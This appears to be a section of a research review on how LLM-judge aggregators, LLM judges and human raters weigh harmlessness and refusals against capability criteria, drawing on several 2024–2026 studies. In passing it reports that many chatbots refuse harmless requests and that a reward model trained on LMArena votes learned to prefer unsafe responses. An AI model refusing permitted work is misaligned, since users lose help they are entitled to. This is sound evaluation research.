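The team changed the panel of judges for the workshop paper. Privacy and bias no longer have separate judges, and the harmlessness rubric now covers both. It puts unauthorised disclosure of personal information and overt hate speech in its lowest band. The other nine judges score truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity.

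Sprejer and colleagues rank the ten judges by their importance in the GAM. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency rank highest, followed closely by creativity and helpfulness. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth rank lowest. They call the low rank of harmlessness concerning for safety-critical uses. They suggest that such a ranking could help developers remove redundant judges, but warn them not to overlook harmlessness. Removing the harmlessness judge would leave the aggregator with no direct measure of harm.

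The ranking separates safety from capability less neatly than the curves in the forum post do, because explanatory depth, a capability criterion, is also in the bottom group. Only one of the ten judges is mainly about safety, and a random order would put it in the bottom three 30% of the time.

### What the importance score measures

The paper defines a judge's importance as 1 minus the p-value of its curve. The p-value is the probability that a judge with no effect would, by chance, appear to have an effect at least as strong as the one observed. It depends on both the size of the effect and how precisely it is estimated. A judge with a small but precisely estimated effect can therefore score higher on importance than a judge with a large effect estimated from few examples.

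The invented example below uses 1,600 training responses, the same number as in the paper (80% of 2,000). It assumes that the criteria are independent and that prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1.76 points, the figure implied by the forum post's GAM.

| Criterion | Effect on the overall score | p-value | Importance (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 point per standard deviation | below 0.001 | 1.00 |
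| Style | 0.1 points per standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Harm, present in 2 responses | 2 points off a harmful response | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Truthfulness has ten times the effect of style, but their importance scores are almost equal. Harm lowers a response's score by two points but ranks below style in importance, because only two responses show its effect. A judge with no effect would get an average importance of 0.5, since its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. P-values for flexible curves are also approximate, and they tend to be too small when the same data were used to choose the curves' flexibility.

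Sprejer and colleagues repeated the fit 20 times, changing the strength of the penalty by up to 20% and the number of pieces per curve by up to two. The ranking was stable, which they took as evidence that the model was not fitting noise. But the runs differed only in these settings, so a chance pattern in the 2,000 responses would show up in all 20. Fitting the model to separate parts of the data and comparing the results would have tested for this. Cao and colleagues did this for the weights they estimated for LLM judges and found reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986.

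The paper's baselines suggest that many different sets of weights would predict the personas' scores about equally well. A linear regression on the mean of the ten judges' scores has an R² of 0.544, compared with 0.575 for the GAM. If that regression used only the mean, as the description suggests, it gave harmlessness the same weight as truthfulness and lost only 0.03 of R². The data therefore contain little information about the right weight for harmlessness, so a low rank is to be expected whether or not the raters care about harm.

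Small differences in R² may not be reliable here. An appendix gives a correlation of 0.62 between the judges' mean score and the scores of the mixed personas, so a linear rescaling of the mean can have an R² of at most 0.38, the square of that correlation. The main text reports an R² of 0.498, so the two results must come from different data or different calculations.

### The instructions to the personas

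The workshop paper prints the prompts for its 14 personas, which show how many of them have a reason to penalise harm. Each persona has a one-line description of its priorities. Three of these descriptions concern safety criteria:

- The Parent prioritises safety and age-appropriate content.
- The Privacy Advocate prioritises privacy protection, anonymity and collecting as little data as possible.
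- The Ethicist looks at consequences and fairness.

The Lawyer, who wants risk assessment, is a borderline case. Of the others, the CEO wants concise, practical answers, the Child wants fun, simple ones, and the Novelist enjoys vivid description.

No persona is instructed to mark down harmful answers. All 14 share a prompt to rate how much they personally like the answer from 0 to 10, with the instruction "Use your own taste; no rubric is enforced." Llama 3.1 405B may still score dangerous answers lower whichever persona it plays. The paper does not compare the personas' scores for harmful and harmless responses, so the size of any such penalty is unknown.

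Averaging over 14 personas dilutes the concerns of the Parent, the Privacy Advocate and the Ethicist. If each of the three takes three points off a harmful answer and the other 11 take off nothing, the average deduction is 3 × 3/14, or 0.64 points. If only the Privacy Advocate takes off three points, for a leak of personal data, the average is 0.21. These aggregators learn from ratings and estimate the average over all personas, so a severe objection counts for more than a mild one, unlike in a Borda count. Still, when 11 of the 14 raters are indifferent, the average deduction will be small, and a model that reproduces it is fitting its target correctly.

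In the main experiment, one randomly chosen persona scores each response. (According to the appendix, the target is the mean of all personas, but the main text treats the mean as a separate experiment.) When Sprejer and colleagues used the mean of all 14 personas as the target, R² rose to 0.695 for the GAM. With GPT-4's original UltraFeedback scores as the target, it was 0.625. Averaging the personas doesn't change the average deduction for harm, but it removes much of the noise, so a real effect of harmlessness should be easier to detect. The paper reports the importance ranking for only one target.

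The team also trained a separate aggregator for each persona, with R² ranging from 0.442 for the Child to 0.693 for the Student. The paper doesn't show these models' harmlessness curves, which could help explain why the pooled model's curve is flat. If the curve rises for the Parent and the Privacy Advocate but stays flat for the CEO, the mixture of personas explains much of the flat pooled curve. If it is flat for all of them, the cause is more likely to be in the responses or the harmlessness scores.

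All of these raters are simulated. No human rated a response for the paper, although it describes its ranking as revealing which qualities humans value most. Its limitations section acknowledges this and adds that using language models as both judges and raters makes the exercise partly circular. A criterion can look important because the two models apply similar standards for, say, clarity.

### Possible causes of the flat curves

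Range restriction is the most likely cause, because most answers in UltraFeedback are probably harmless, though neither the post nor the paper shows how the harmlessness scores were distributed. Under the workshop paper's rubric, an ordinary harmless answer gets at least 3 out of 4, and it gets a 4 only if it anticipates risks or teaches the user about safe use. On a question about French verbs, the difference between 3 and 4 has nothing to do with danger and few raters would care about it, so a flat curve over that part of the scale may be correct. The curve's shape below 1, where the rubric places instructions for violence, depends on how many such answers the sample contains.

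Overlap between the rubrics probably contributes too, because it raises the p-values of the judges involved. The helpfulness rubric puts answers that suggest harmful actions in its lowest band, so the helpfulness judge's scores, like the truthfulness judge's, already reflect some of the harm. Overlap could also explain why the other two judges are at the bottom. The honesty and truthfulness rubrics both penalise invented citations, and an answer with little explanatory depth is likely to lose points for helpfulness as well.

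In the forum post, harmlessness, privacy and bias may also have split a single effect, since an answer that exposes someone's address is both harmful and bad for privacy. The workshop paper removed this possibility by merging the three, and harmlessness still ranked near the bottom. The split is therefore unlikely to fully explain the low ranking, although the comparison is loose because the importance measure also changed.

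Noise in the harmlessness scores is hard to assess because the team did not report how consistently the judge scores the same answer. Under its rubric, the judge should choose the lower score when in doubt about severity, which could spread out the scores of borderline answers for reasons the personas don't share.

Raters might also treat harm as a veto, which a neural network can represent but a GAM cannot. Here the neural network's R² was barely higher than the GAM's (0.578 against 0.575). This is only weak evidence against a veto, because predicting the ratings of a few dangerous answers perfectly would barely raise R².

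The team's 20 runs rule out only one of these explanations, an accident of the model settings. The comparison of targets shows that disagreement among the personas limits R², but the team does not connect this to the weight of any single judge. Avalos's conclusion that the aggregator puts performance ahead of safety is a fair description of the fitted curves, but the data do not show how the aggregator would treat a dangerous but well-written answer.

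### Tests with corrupted raters and judges

Sprejer and colleagues also tested the aggregators on bad data. In one set of tests, they replaced some of the personas with corrupted versions. Some of these scored consistently up to two points too high or too low, some added random errors of up to three points, and some squeezed their scores from a range of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8. With random errors, R² stayed above 0.50 even when 30% of the personas were corrupted. Consistent bias and squeezed scores lowered R² more, to below 0.40 when 50% of the personas were corrupted.

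In the other set, they distorted the judges' scores, making the judges harsher, more generous or more reluctant to use the ends of the scale. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned aggregators were fairly stable and the GAM was the most stable. According to the paper, this is because a learned aggregator estimates how each judge uses the scale. All the distortions preserved the order of a judge's scores, so a flexible curve can undo them.

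None of these tests changes how much the raters care about safety relative to everything else. Compressing the scores reduces a three-point deduction for harm to 1.8 points, but it shrinks the reward for relevance by the same factor. The forum post had proposed more relevant experiments, such as training on a persona with bad safety preferences or giving a judge a rubric that disregards safety, to see whether the aggregator would learn the flaw or be robust to it. The workshop paper reports neither experiment.

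### Other learned aggregators

The team has yet to check the pattern against human ratings. In a later travel grant request, Manifund's *interpretable multi llm judge system for alignment evaluation*, a collaborator lists limited validation against human labels among the project's risks. The collaborator also concedes that the personas may not fully capture real preferences and names benchmarking on human annotations as future work.

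*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does fit an aggregator to human choices, though on a narrower question. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. A language model had written one answer with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. An LLM was given some of the choices and generated criteria that might explain them, 12 in one run. A logistic regression then learned the criteria's weights from 291 pairs in which the participant found one answer much better. It predicted 72.8% of the choices of participants it had not been trained on, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge without examples. This accuracy may be close to the limit, because when ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer only 73.9% of the time in cases where they had first found one much better.

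The criterion closest to privacy or bias in that model is whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. Its standardised coefficient is −0.201, against +0.386 for the relevance of the personal details, so it has about half the effect per standard deviation. But another criterion, whether assumptions are proportionate, has a coefficient of +0.323 and seems to measure much the same thing. Together, the two could outweigh relevance. Serious privacy violations were also unlikely in these data, because participants were instructed to leave out sensitive information.

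*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds measured features of a response, such as its toxicity and its semantic similarity to the prompt, to reward models that otherwise work from the text alone. The full set of features raises accuracy on pairs of responses by roughly 7 to 11%, and toxicity, a safety criterion, brings the largest gain of any single feature. The size of that gain depends on how much the responses vary in toxicity and on how much of it the reward model had already picked up from the text, so it doesn't measure the weight the model gives to toxicity.

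Cao and colleagues fit the largest set of weights. For each of 17 datasets, they learn new weights for a judge's comparisons on 87 attributes to best predict the reference labels. This raises average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improve. The effect of an attribute depends on the dataset and can even change direction. For example, longer answers tend to win in Nectar but lose in PPE Best-of-K. The weight of harmlessness could vary in the same way, so a flat curve on UltraFeedback is weak evidence about aggregators trained on other data. Cao and colleagues also fit weights to predict the judges' own verdicts, and in that analysis harmfulness is in the top quarter of the 87 attributes by size of weight.

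## How LLM judges weigh criteria in an overall verdict

Researchers can read an aggregator's weights from its coefficients or curves, but they have to infer an LLM judge's weights from its verdicts because the judge only names a winner. Two studies that do this seem to contradict each other. *Style Outweighs Substance* concluded in 2024 that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that harmfulness had the largest average weight of 87 attributes, ahead of final-answer correctness. The studies have no judge in common, but differences in method could explain much of the contradiction.

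### Five criteria and an overall score

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Benjamin Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. A judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and a model's score is its win rate against the baseline. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They told the judge to use only these criteria and to keep them separate, but didn't specify how much each should count.

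This gave every model an overall score and five criterion scores. The table shows how strongly each criterion score correlated with the overall score across models, averaged over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Average correlation with overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
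| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Safety ranks fourth of the five criteria, and the judges differ most on it. But most models had nearly identical safety scores, so the data contain little information about its weight. The instructions made such ties likely. They defined safety as answering only the safe parts of a prompt when a full answer would break the law or could hurt someone, and they required the judge to call a tie when in doubt, so two competent answers to a question about spreadsheets should tie on safety.

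A correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so a few models can produce most of it. The models included OPT-125M, a very small older model, and a version of Llama 3 with no training as an assistant. Both probably did badly on several criteria, which would raise all the correlations.

The criteria also overlap. If style correlates with the overall score at 0.999 and safety at 0.727, the correlation between style and safety must be between about 0.70 and 0.76. The range is approximate because the figures are averages over four judges. Models with higher style scores therefore tended to have higher safety scores, and the separate correlations with the overall score cannot show which of the two the judge was rewarding. The near-perfect correlation for style may be partly a halo effect, because the judge wrote all six verdicts in one reply.

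Even if a judge never lets quality offset harm, safety can have little effect on a leaderboard that averages over questions. Suppose the judge always rejects the more harmful answer, but only five of 500 questions invite harmful answers. A model that answers all five harmfully loses at most one percentage point of its win rate, while differences on the other 495 questions can change the win rate by tens of points.

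### Planted faults and SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4o mini, more directly by planting faults in the highest-scoring model's answers and running the benchmark again. Making the wording bland and repetitive lowered the model's score by 8%, and adding a factual error lowered it by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

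The comparison is less clear than these figures suggest because the faults differ in size. For the factual errors, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer. In their printed example, the only change to a long answer about building a chatbot is that it now recommends leaving data unnormalised. The sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line. The results show that one serious error can count against an answer less than an unpleasant tone throughout, but they do not measure the weight of correctness relative to tone.

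None of the four faults made an answer less safe, and the prompt for sarcasm ruled out anything offensive or harmful. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about how judges weigh safety, and the claim that they neglect it depends on correlations between models' scores.

SOS-Bench, from the same paper, is a second source of such correlations. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items in total, into separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The safety items include jailbreak prompts, toxic statements, questions that test for social bias, and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Every item has a known correct answer, so the scores do not depend on a judge's preferences.

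The table compares SOS-Bench safety scores with Arena-Hard-Auto scores for models trained on three datasets. Each model appears before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

| Model | SOS-Bench safety | Arena-Hard-Auto score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 51.0 | 12.4 |
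| Magpie | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Across these six models, the two scores have a correlation of −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Magpie had the lowest safety score and the second-highest score from the judge. A high rank on Arena-Hard-Auto is therefore no evidence that a model is safe. But the two benchmarks use different prompts, and the judge did not grade the models' answers to the safety items, so it might have penalised the dangerous ones heavily if it had.

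Feuer and colleagues studied a single judge-based benchmark and advise against assuming that all such benchmarks share its biases. Their results support the narrow conclusion that safety hardly affects a leaderboard's ranking when its questions rarely raise safety issues.

### Separating perception from prioritization

Two LLM judges may choose different winners because they assess the responses' individual attributes differently or because they weight those attributes differently. Cao and colleagues call these differences in perception and prioritization. In JudgeProfile, a judge's comparisons on single attributes, such as clarity or harmfulness, measure perception, and the fitted weights measure prioritization.

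One pair of responses in the data answers the question "What is the best home workout?" Response A says that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, while response B lists exercises. All 21 judges rated B more specific. Nineteen rated A more conservative about safety, and none rated B more so. Yet they split 10 to 11 on which response was better overall. Differences in how much weight the judges give to caution and detail could explain this split, but disagreement about which response has more of each cannot.

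The full study covers 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. The 21 judges come from seven families of models released in 2025 and 2026 and have between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge compared every pair on all 87 attributes, with a separate call for each attribute, then repeated each comparison with the order of the responses reversed, for a total of 182.7 million calls. An attribute counts only if the judge picks the same response both times, which removes answers that depend on position.

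For each judge, a logistic regression then predicts the overall choice:

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(b + Σ wₖdₖ))]

Here dₖ is +1 if the judge consistently finds more of attribute k in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it finds no consistent difference. The weight wₖ shows how much attribute k changes the odds when the other attributes stay the same, and b allows for a general tendency to choose A. Across the 19 judges in the main analysis, the regression predicts 82% of overall choices correctly on pairs it was not fitted to. (The two smallest models chose the response in position B about 80% of the time in attribute comparisons, so the main analysis leaves them out.)

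Judges mostly perceived attributes the same way. When two judges chose the same winner, their attribute judgments agreed 91.9% of the time, and when they chose different winners, 85.9%. This high agreement depends on excluding inconsistent answers. If the analysis uses only one presentation order, judges agree on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% against 76.7%). The 91.9% and 85.9% figures also leave out considerable disagreement about whether an attribute differs at all.

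When two judges chose different winners, both found a consistent difference in harmfulness in only 5.0% of pairs. In those cases, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, compared with 66.0% for the equivalent measure of final-answer correctness. This high agreement on harmfulness is compatible with the poor agreement on safety in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, because judges can agree on clear cases and still draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

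### The weight of harmfulness

To make judges comparable, Cao and colleagues divide each judge's weights by their average size, so an attribute of average importance has a value of 1. The table gives each selected attribute's average weight across all 21 judges, ignoring signs.

| Attribute | Average size of weight | Pairs in which a judge finds a consistent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 13% |
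| Final-answer correctness | 3.9 | 35% |
| Strategy quality | 3.0 | 54% |
| Instruction adherence | 2.3 | 50% |
| Refusal tendency | 1.7 | 19% |
| Relevance | 1.3 | 47% |
| Safety conservatism | 1.1 | 25% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 65% |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 38% |

Harmfulness has the largest weight of all 87 attributes, and its average sign is negative, so judges penalise it. This is strong evidence that judges do not generally neglect safety. Range restriction has not hidden the effect, because even 13% of 50,013 pairs is about 6,300 pairs per judge. Noise is not a serious problem either, because when a judge detects a difference in harmfulness, it gives the same answer in both orders 83% of the time, the highest rate for any attribute.

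In 87% of pairs, though, a judge finds no consistent difference in harmfulness, so its large weight has no effect on the score. If the attributes varied independently and favoured A and B equally often, each one's contribution to the variation in the judge's score would be proportional to its squared weight times the share of pairs in which it differs. By this rough measure, harmfulness drops to third, behind final-answer correctness and strategy quality, and contributes about two-thirds as much as correctness.

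Other criteria can outweigh harmfulness even when its weight is large. When each judge's own ratings are used, the average weights for the 19 main judges are −5.71 for harmfulness, +4.29 for final-answer correctness and +3.20 for strategy quality. In a weighted sum, a response that is more harmful but better on both other attributes therefore scores 1.78 higher. The regression cannot represent a veto, so a real judge may still reject that response. The regression also records only which response is more harmful, not by how much. Slightly careless advice and instructions for a weapon both count as −1, so the fitted weight is an average over whatever mixture of mild and severe harm the datasets contain.

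The estimate depends on whose ratings go into the regression. When Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with one shared set of attribute ratings, based on the majority direction among the 19 judges, the average weight of harmfulness shrank from −5.71 to −2.54. Strategy quality (+3.88), final-answer correctness (+3.26) and calibration (+3.26), which is how well the response's confidence matches its accuracy, all had larger weights.

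This drop may partly result from how the shared ratings work. Judges who find no consistent difference do not count toward the majority, so if one judge finds A more harmful and the other 18 find no difference, the shared rating still marks A as more harmful. This adds many weak or doubtful cases for an attribute on which most judges usually see no difference. A judge's own harmfulness ratings may also partly reflect which response it prefers, even though it gives them in separate calls, and shared ratings would weaken that link. Harmfulness keeps a substantial weight in both versions, but it ranks first only with each judge's own ratings.

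Privacy and social bias are harder to assess because neither is among the 87 attributes. A judge could count disclosing someone's address as harmful, and a prejudiced answer as harmful, disrespectful or lacking in neutrality. The weights of those attributes do not show how much privacy or bias matters on its own, so the finding about harmfulness does not contradict the flat curves for privacy and bias in Faustino's post.

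### Differences between judges

The weights that Cao and colleagues fitted reflect stable differences between judges. Each judge's weights had a reliability above 0.9, while the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.609. If all judges had the same priorities, estimation noise would have reduced that correlation only to 0.944. Using the shared attribute ratings for every judge gave an average correlation of 0.575, so differences in how judges rate the attributes do not explain the differences in their weights.

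Harmfulness is one of the attributes on which judges differ most. Its normalised weight averages −5.71 across judges, with a standard deviation of 2.47, about five times what noise would produce. A judge one standard deviation closer to zero would have a weight of about −3.2, roughly as large as the average weight of strategy quality. Some judges therefore appear to penalise harm much more than others, so a developer who replaces one judge with another may change the penalty without noticing.

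Judges also differ in how they weigh capability criteria. With shared ratings, Gemma 4 31B gives instruction adherence more weight than correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gives empathy more weight than correctness. Mistral Small's largest positive weight is for formatting. These weights are individually modest. The largest positive weight for any judge, 0.52 for instruction adherence in Gemma 4 31B, raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50% to 63%.

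How judges weigh criteria affects their verdicts even when they appear to perceive the responses alike. Cao and colleagues examined cases where two judges had consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Some of the 14.5% may come from differences in degree, unmeasured qualities or noise rather than different weights.

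Another test replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5 27B. The regression then predicted 79.9% of the judges' choices, down from 82.2%. Judges' priorities differ measurably, but the differences do not change the winner on most pairs in these datasets. They could matter more on conflict pairs.

Weights for a single dataset are much less certain. The estimated reliability of a judge's weights is about 0.41 for UltraFeedback alone. The study includes 2,500 UltraFeedback pairs, and at the average rate a judge would find a consistent difference in harmfulness in only about 315 of them. The large overall weight is better evidence of how these judges behave across many kinds of prompt than of how they treat any one dataset.

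### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A model's average score | A pair of responses |
| Judges | 4, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21, including Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 |
| Attributes | 5, in the same reply as the verdict | 87, each in separate calls |
| Statistic | One correlation per criterion | One regression with all attributes |
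| Result for safety | Fourth of 5 | Harmfulness first of 87 |

Newer judges may give more weight to harm, but the studies cannot show this because they used different methods for older and newer judges. Testing for a change would require running GPT-4o or another early judge through JudgeProfile, or giving newer judges the five-criterion instructions.

The apparent weight of a criterion can depend heavily on the statistic used, even when the judges are the same. Cao and colleagues also checked how well each attribute alone predicts the reference labels, which are the preferred responses recorded in the datasets. Choosing the less harmful response matches the label 60.7% of the time, which ranks harmfulness 69th of the 87 attributes. Choosing the response with the more correct final answer matches it 78.8% of the time. The labels come from people, other models and benchmarks, so this test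 doesn't measure the judges' own verdicts. But a criterion can also predict poorly on its own because of the attributes that accompany it. If the safer response is often less specific or complete, choosing by harmlessness alone will often pick the losing response, even if the judge penalises harm heavily. The regression holds the other attributes constant, so it can recover that penalty.

The 2026 evidence is stronger for estimating how much weight a judge gives to safety, because it uses individual pairs, thousands of which differ in harmfulness, and separates overlapping attributes. The 2024 results are more relevant to how safety affects a leaderboard. That effect depends on the questions as well as the judge, so a judge that weighs harmfulness heavily can still produce a ranking that barely reflects safety.

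### Changing the weights

Separating attribute judgments from weights also lets developers change the weights without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues used this approach to achieve the gain in agreement described earlier, which averaged about 5.5 percentage points.

Much of that gain comes from RM-Bench, where agreement rose by 29 points. In the study's RM-Bench pairs, the correct response is always plain and the incorrect one is elaborate and formatted, so new weights can reach high accuracy by favouring plainness. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. Agreement rose from 60.24% to 63.47% on HH-RLHF but fell by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. Kimi K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5% on JudgeBench. A weighted sum of attribute judgments can lose information that a strong judge uses in its direct verdict.

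Reweighting needs few examples. With 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning, which updates the judge itself, on all four judges tested, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four when all the training labels were used. Both methods adjust the judge to fit the labels, so they make it safer only if the labels penalise harm.

A simpler option is to write a rubric. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches using the six attributes with the largest weights for each judge and dataset. They put these attributes into a written rubric and also fitted new weights to them. To see whether the rubric changed the judge's priorities as intended, they measured how similar the judge's fitted weights were to the target weights learned from the labels, with 100 meaning identical proportions.

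| Judge | Agreement with labels, no rubric | With rubric | Six attributes reweighted | Similarity to target, no rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

The rubric improved agreement for all four judges, but it did not consistently move their weights toward the target. Two judges' weights moved much closer, Llama 4 Scout's barely moved, and Qwen3.5 4B's moved further away. The judges' original attribute judgments also became worse at predicting their choices, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed the attributes, or made them combine attributes in ways a weighted sum cannot capture. The experiment does not distinguish between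 these explanations.

Adding "harmlessness" to a list of criteria therefore does not guarantee that it will get the intended weight. More detailed instructions can greatly affect safety verdicts, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found on the safety tasks of RewardBench. Its safety rubrics describe a correct refusal, penalise answers that repeat or amplify harmful content, and warn against refusing harmless requests. They raised accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% for Qwen3 4B and from 71.6% to 84.5% for Qwen3 1.7B. Both models scored lower when they instead reasoned at length before the verdict (87.7% and 71.7%). The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, was already slightly below chance at 47.8% and fell to 44.0% with the rubrics.

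These gains show that a capable judge can apply a detailed safety policy, but not how it would weigh that policy against other criteria. Each part of RewardBench had its own rubric, so the judge received safety instructions only on safety tasks. A general rubric that rewards relevance, detail and reasoning as well as safety would still need a rule for cases where the more harmful response is better on the other three.

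## What human choices reward

If a reward model gives safety a small weight, the model may fit its data badly, or the people who labelled the data may have cared little about safety. Researchers can tell these apart by regressing human choices on features of the responses. The results differ between datasets, even in sign. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, voters tend to vote against refusals. In HH-RLHF, the labellers tended to reject answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. A reward model that fits its labels well should therefore penalise many refusals if trained on LMArena and reward many if trained on HH-RLHF.

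### Finding features that predict a choice

Regressions of this kind usually start from features that researchers chose in advance, so they can miss features nobody thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts the features from the data instead. The researchers turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, then summarises each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results do not match the feature's values better than chance.

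For each remaining feature, a logistic regression predicts the human choice from the differences between the two responses in that feature and in length. Movva and colleagues convert the feature's coefficient into the change in a response's win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival instead of less, at equal length.

Each regression includes only one feature and length, so it cannot separate the effects of features that occur together. The features also miss part of what people respond to, since on average they achieve about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where raters explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked inactive features.

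Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Their results therefore show how people trade safety against style or against getting an answer at all, but provide little evidence of how people trade safety against correctness.

### Opposite signs in LMArena and HH-RLHF

The table lists safety and refusal features from three of the seven datasets, with one formatting feature for comparison. PRISM contains conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, often on contentious subjects.

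| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
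| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 4% |

Refusal has the largest effect of any feature in LMArena. When Movva and colleagues read the response pairs with the strongest values for refusal, they found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests. The other response in the pair often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose it. Many chatbots also refuse harmless requests, so people may dislike refusals partly because they are useless to them.

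LMArena voters preferred the more sexually explicit answer even when the tamer one also tried to do what they had asked, so they were not just reacting against refusals. At least one response explicitly refuses in 8.8% of LMArena pairs. When Movva and colleagues removed all of these pairs, avoiding sexual content lowered a response's chance of winning by as much as before. Whether this preference counts against safety depends on the policy, since some developers might allow an adult to request sexual roleplay, but the votes on illegal or toxic requests are harder to excuse.

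Formatting affects LMArena votes less than refusal does, but it appears in nearly three times as many pairs. Squaring each effect and multiplying by prevalence gives a rough measure of its contribution to the variation in votes, and the two contributions are about equal (0.016 for formatting and 0.015 for refusal). This doesn't mean voters care about the two equally, because the measure also depends on how often each appears.

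A reward model trained on these votes learns the voters' aversion to refusals. Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena, starting from the language model Llama 3.2 3B, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. It chose the right response on 8.9% of the safety items, where random guessing would get 25%. Noise or a shortage of safety examples would pull the accuracy toward 25%, so a score this far below chance means that the model learned from the votes to prefer the wrong responses.

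The same votes affect LMArena's public ranking, which uses chess-style Elo scores. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in pairs where the refusal feature was strong, then recomputed the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises the expected win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to about 66%. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Reversing the votes assumes that the refusing response should have won each of those comparisons, so these shifts are estimates under one safety policy.

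### How the prompt decides the sign of a refusal

In HH-RLHF, annotators were less likely to choose responses that engage with violent or illegal requests, and also less likely to choose responses that deflect or claim not to know. Both effects are 14 points, but deflection is more than twice as common as engagement with such requests. A regression with a single "did not answer" feature would average over prompts where annotators preferred a non-answer and prompts where they preferred an answer.

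Suppose that refusing raises a response's win rate by 30 points on dangerous prompts and lowers it by 30 points on harmless ones. Among pairs in which one response refuses, the average effect of refusing is −18 points if a fifth of the prompts are dangerous, zero if half are, and +18 if four-fifths are, even though the raters and their standards are the same in all three cases. To measure how raters value refusal, an analyst would have to estimate the effect of refusing separately for dangerous and harmless prompts, or add a term for the product of refusal and danger.

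This averaging may explain part of a puzzling result in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, which added measured features to reward models on HH-RLHF. The table shows how each feature changed AUC, which measures how well the model separates chosen from rejected responses (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

| Input to the reward model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal flag | 0.76 |
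| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 |

The refusal flag helps least. It appears in nearly the same share of chosen and rejected responses, about 72–73% of each, and the paper concludes that refusal does not strongly distinguish what people prefer. But the rates would also be similar if raters favored refusals on dangerous prompts about as often as they rejected them on harmless ones. The flag probably also catches apologies and hedges in responses that go on to answer, since a true refusal rate above 70% is implausible for a dataset full of ordinary questions. Either way, the flag's small contribution is only weak evidence that the raters were indifferent to refusals.

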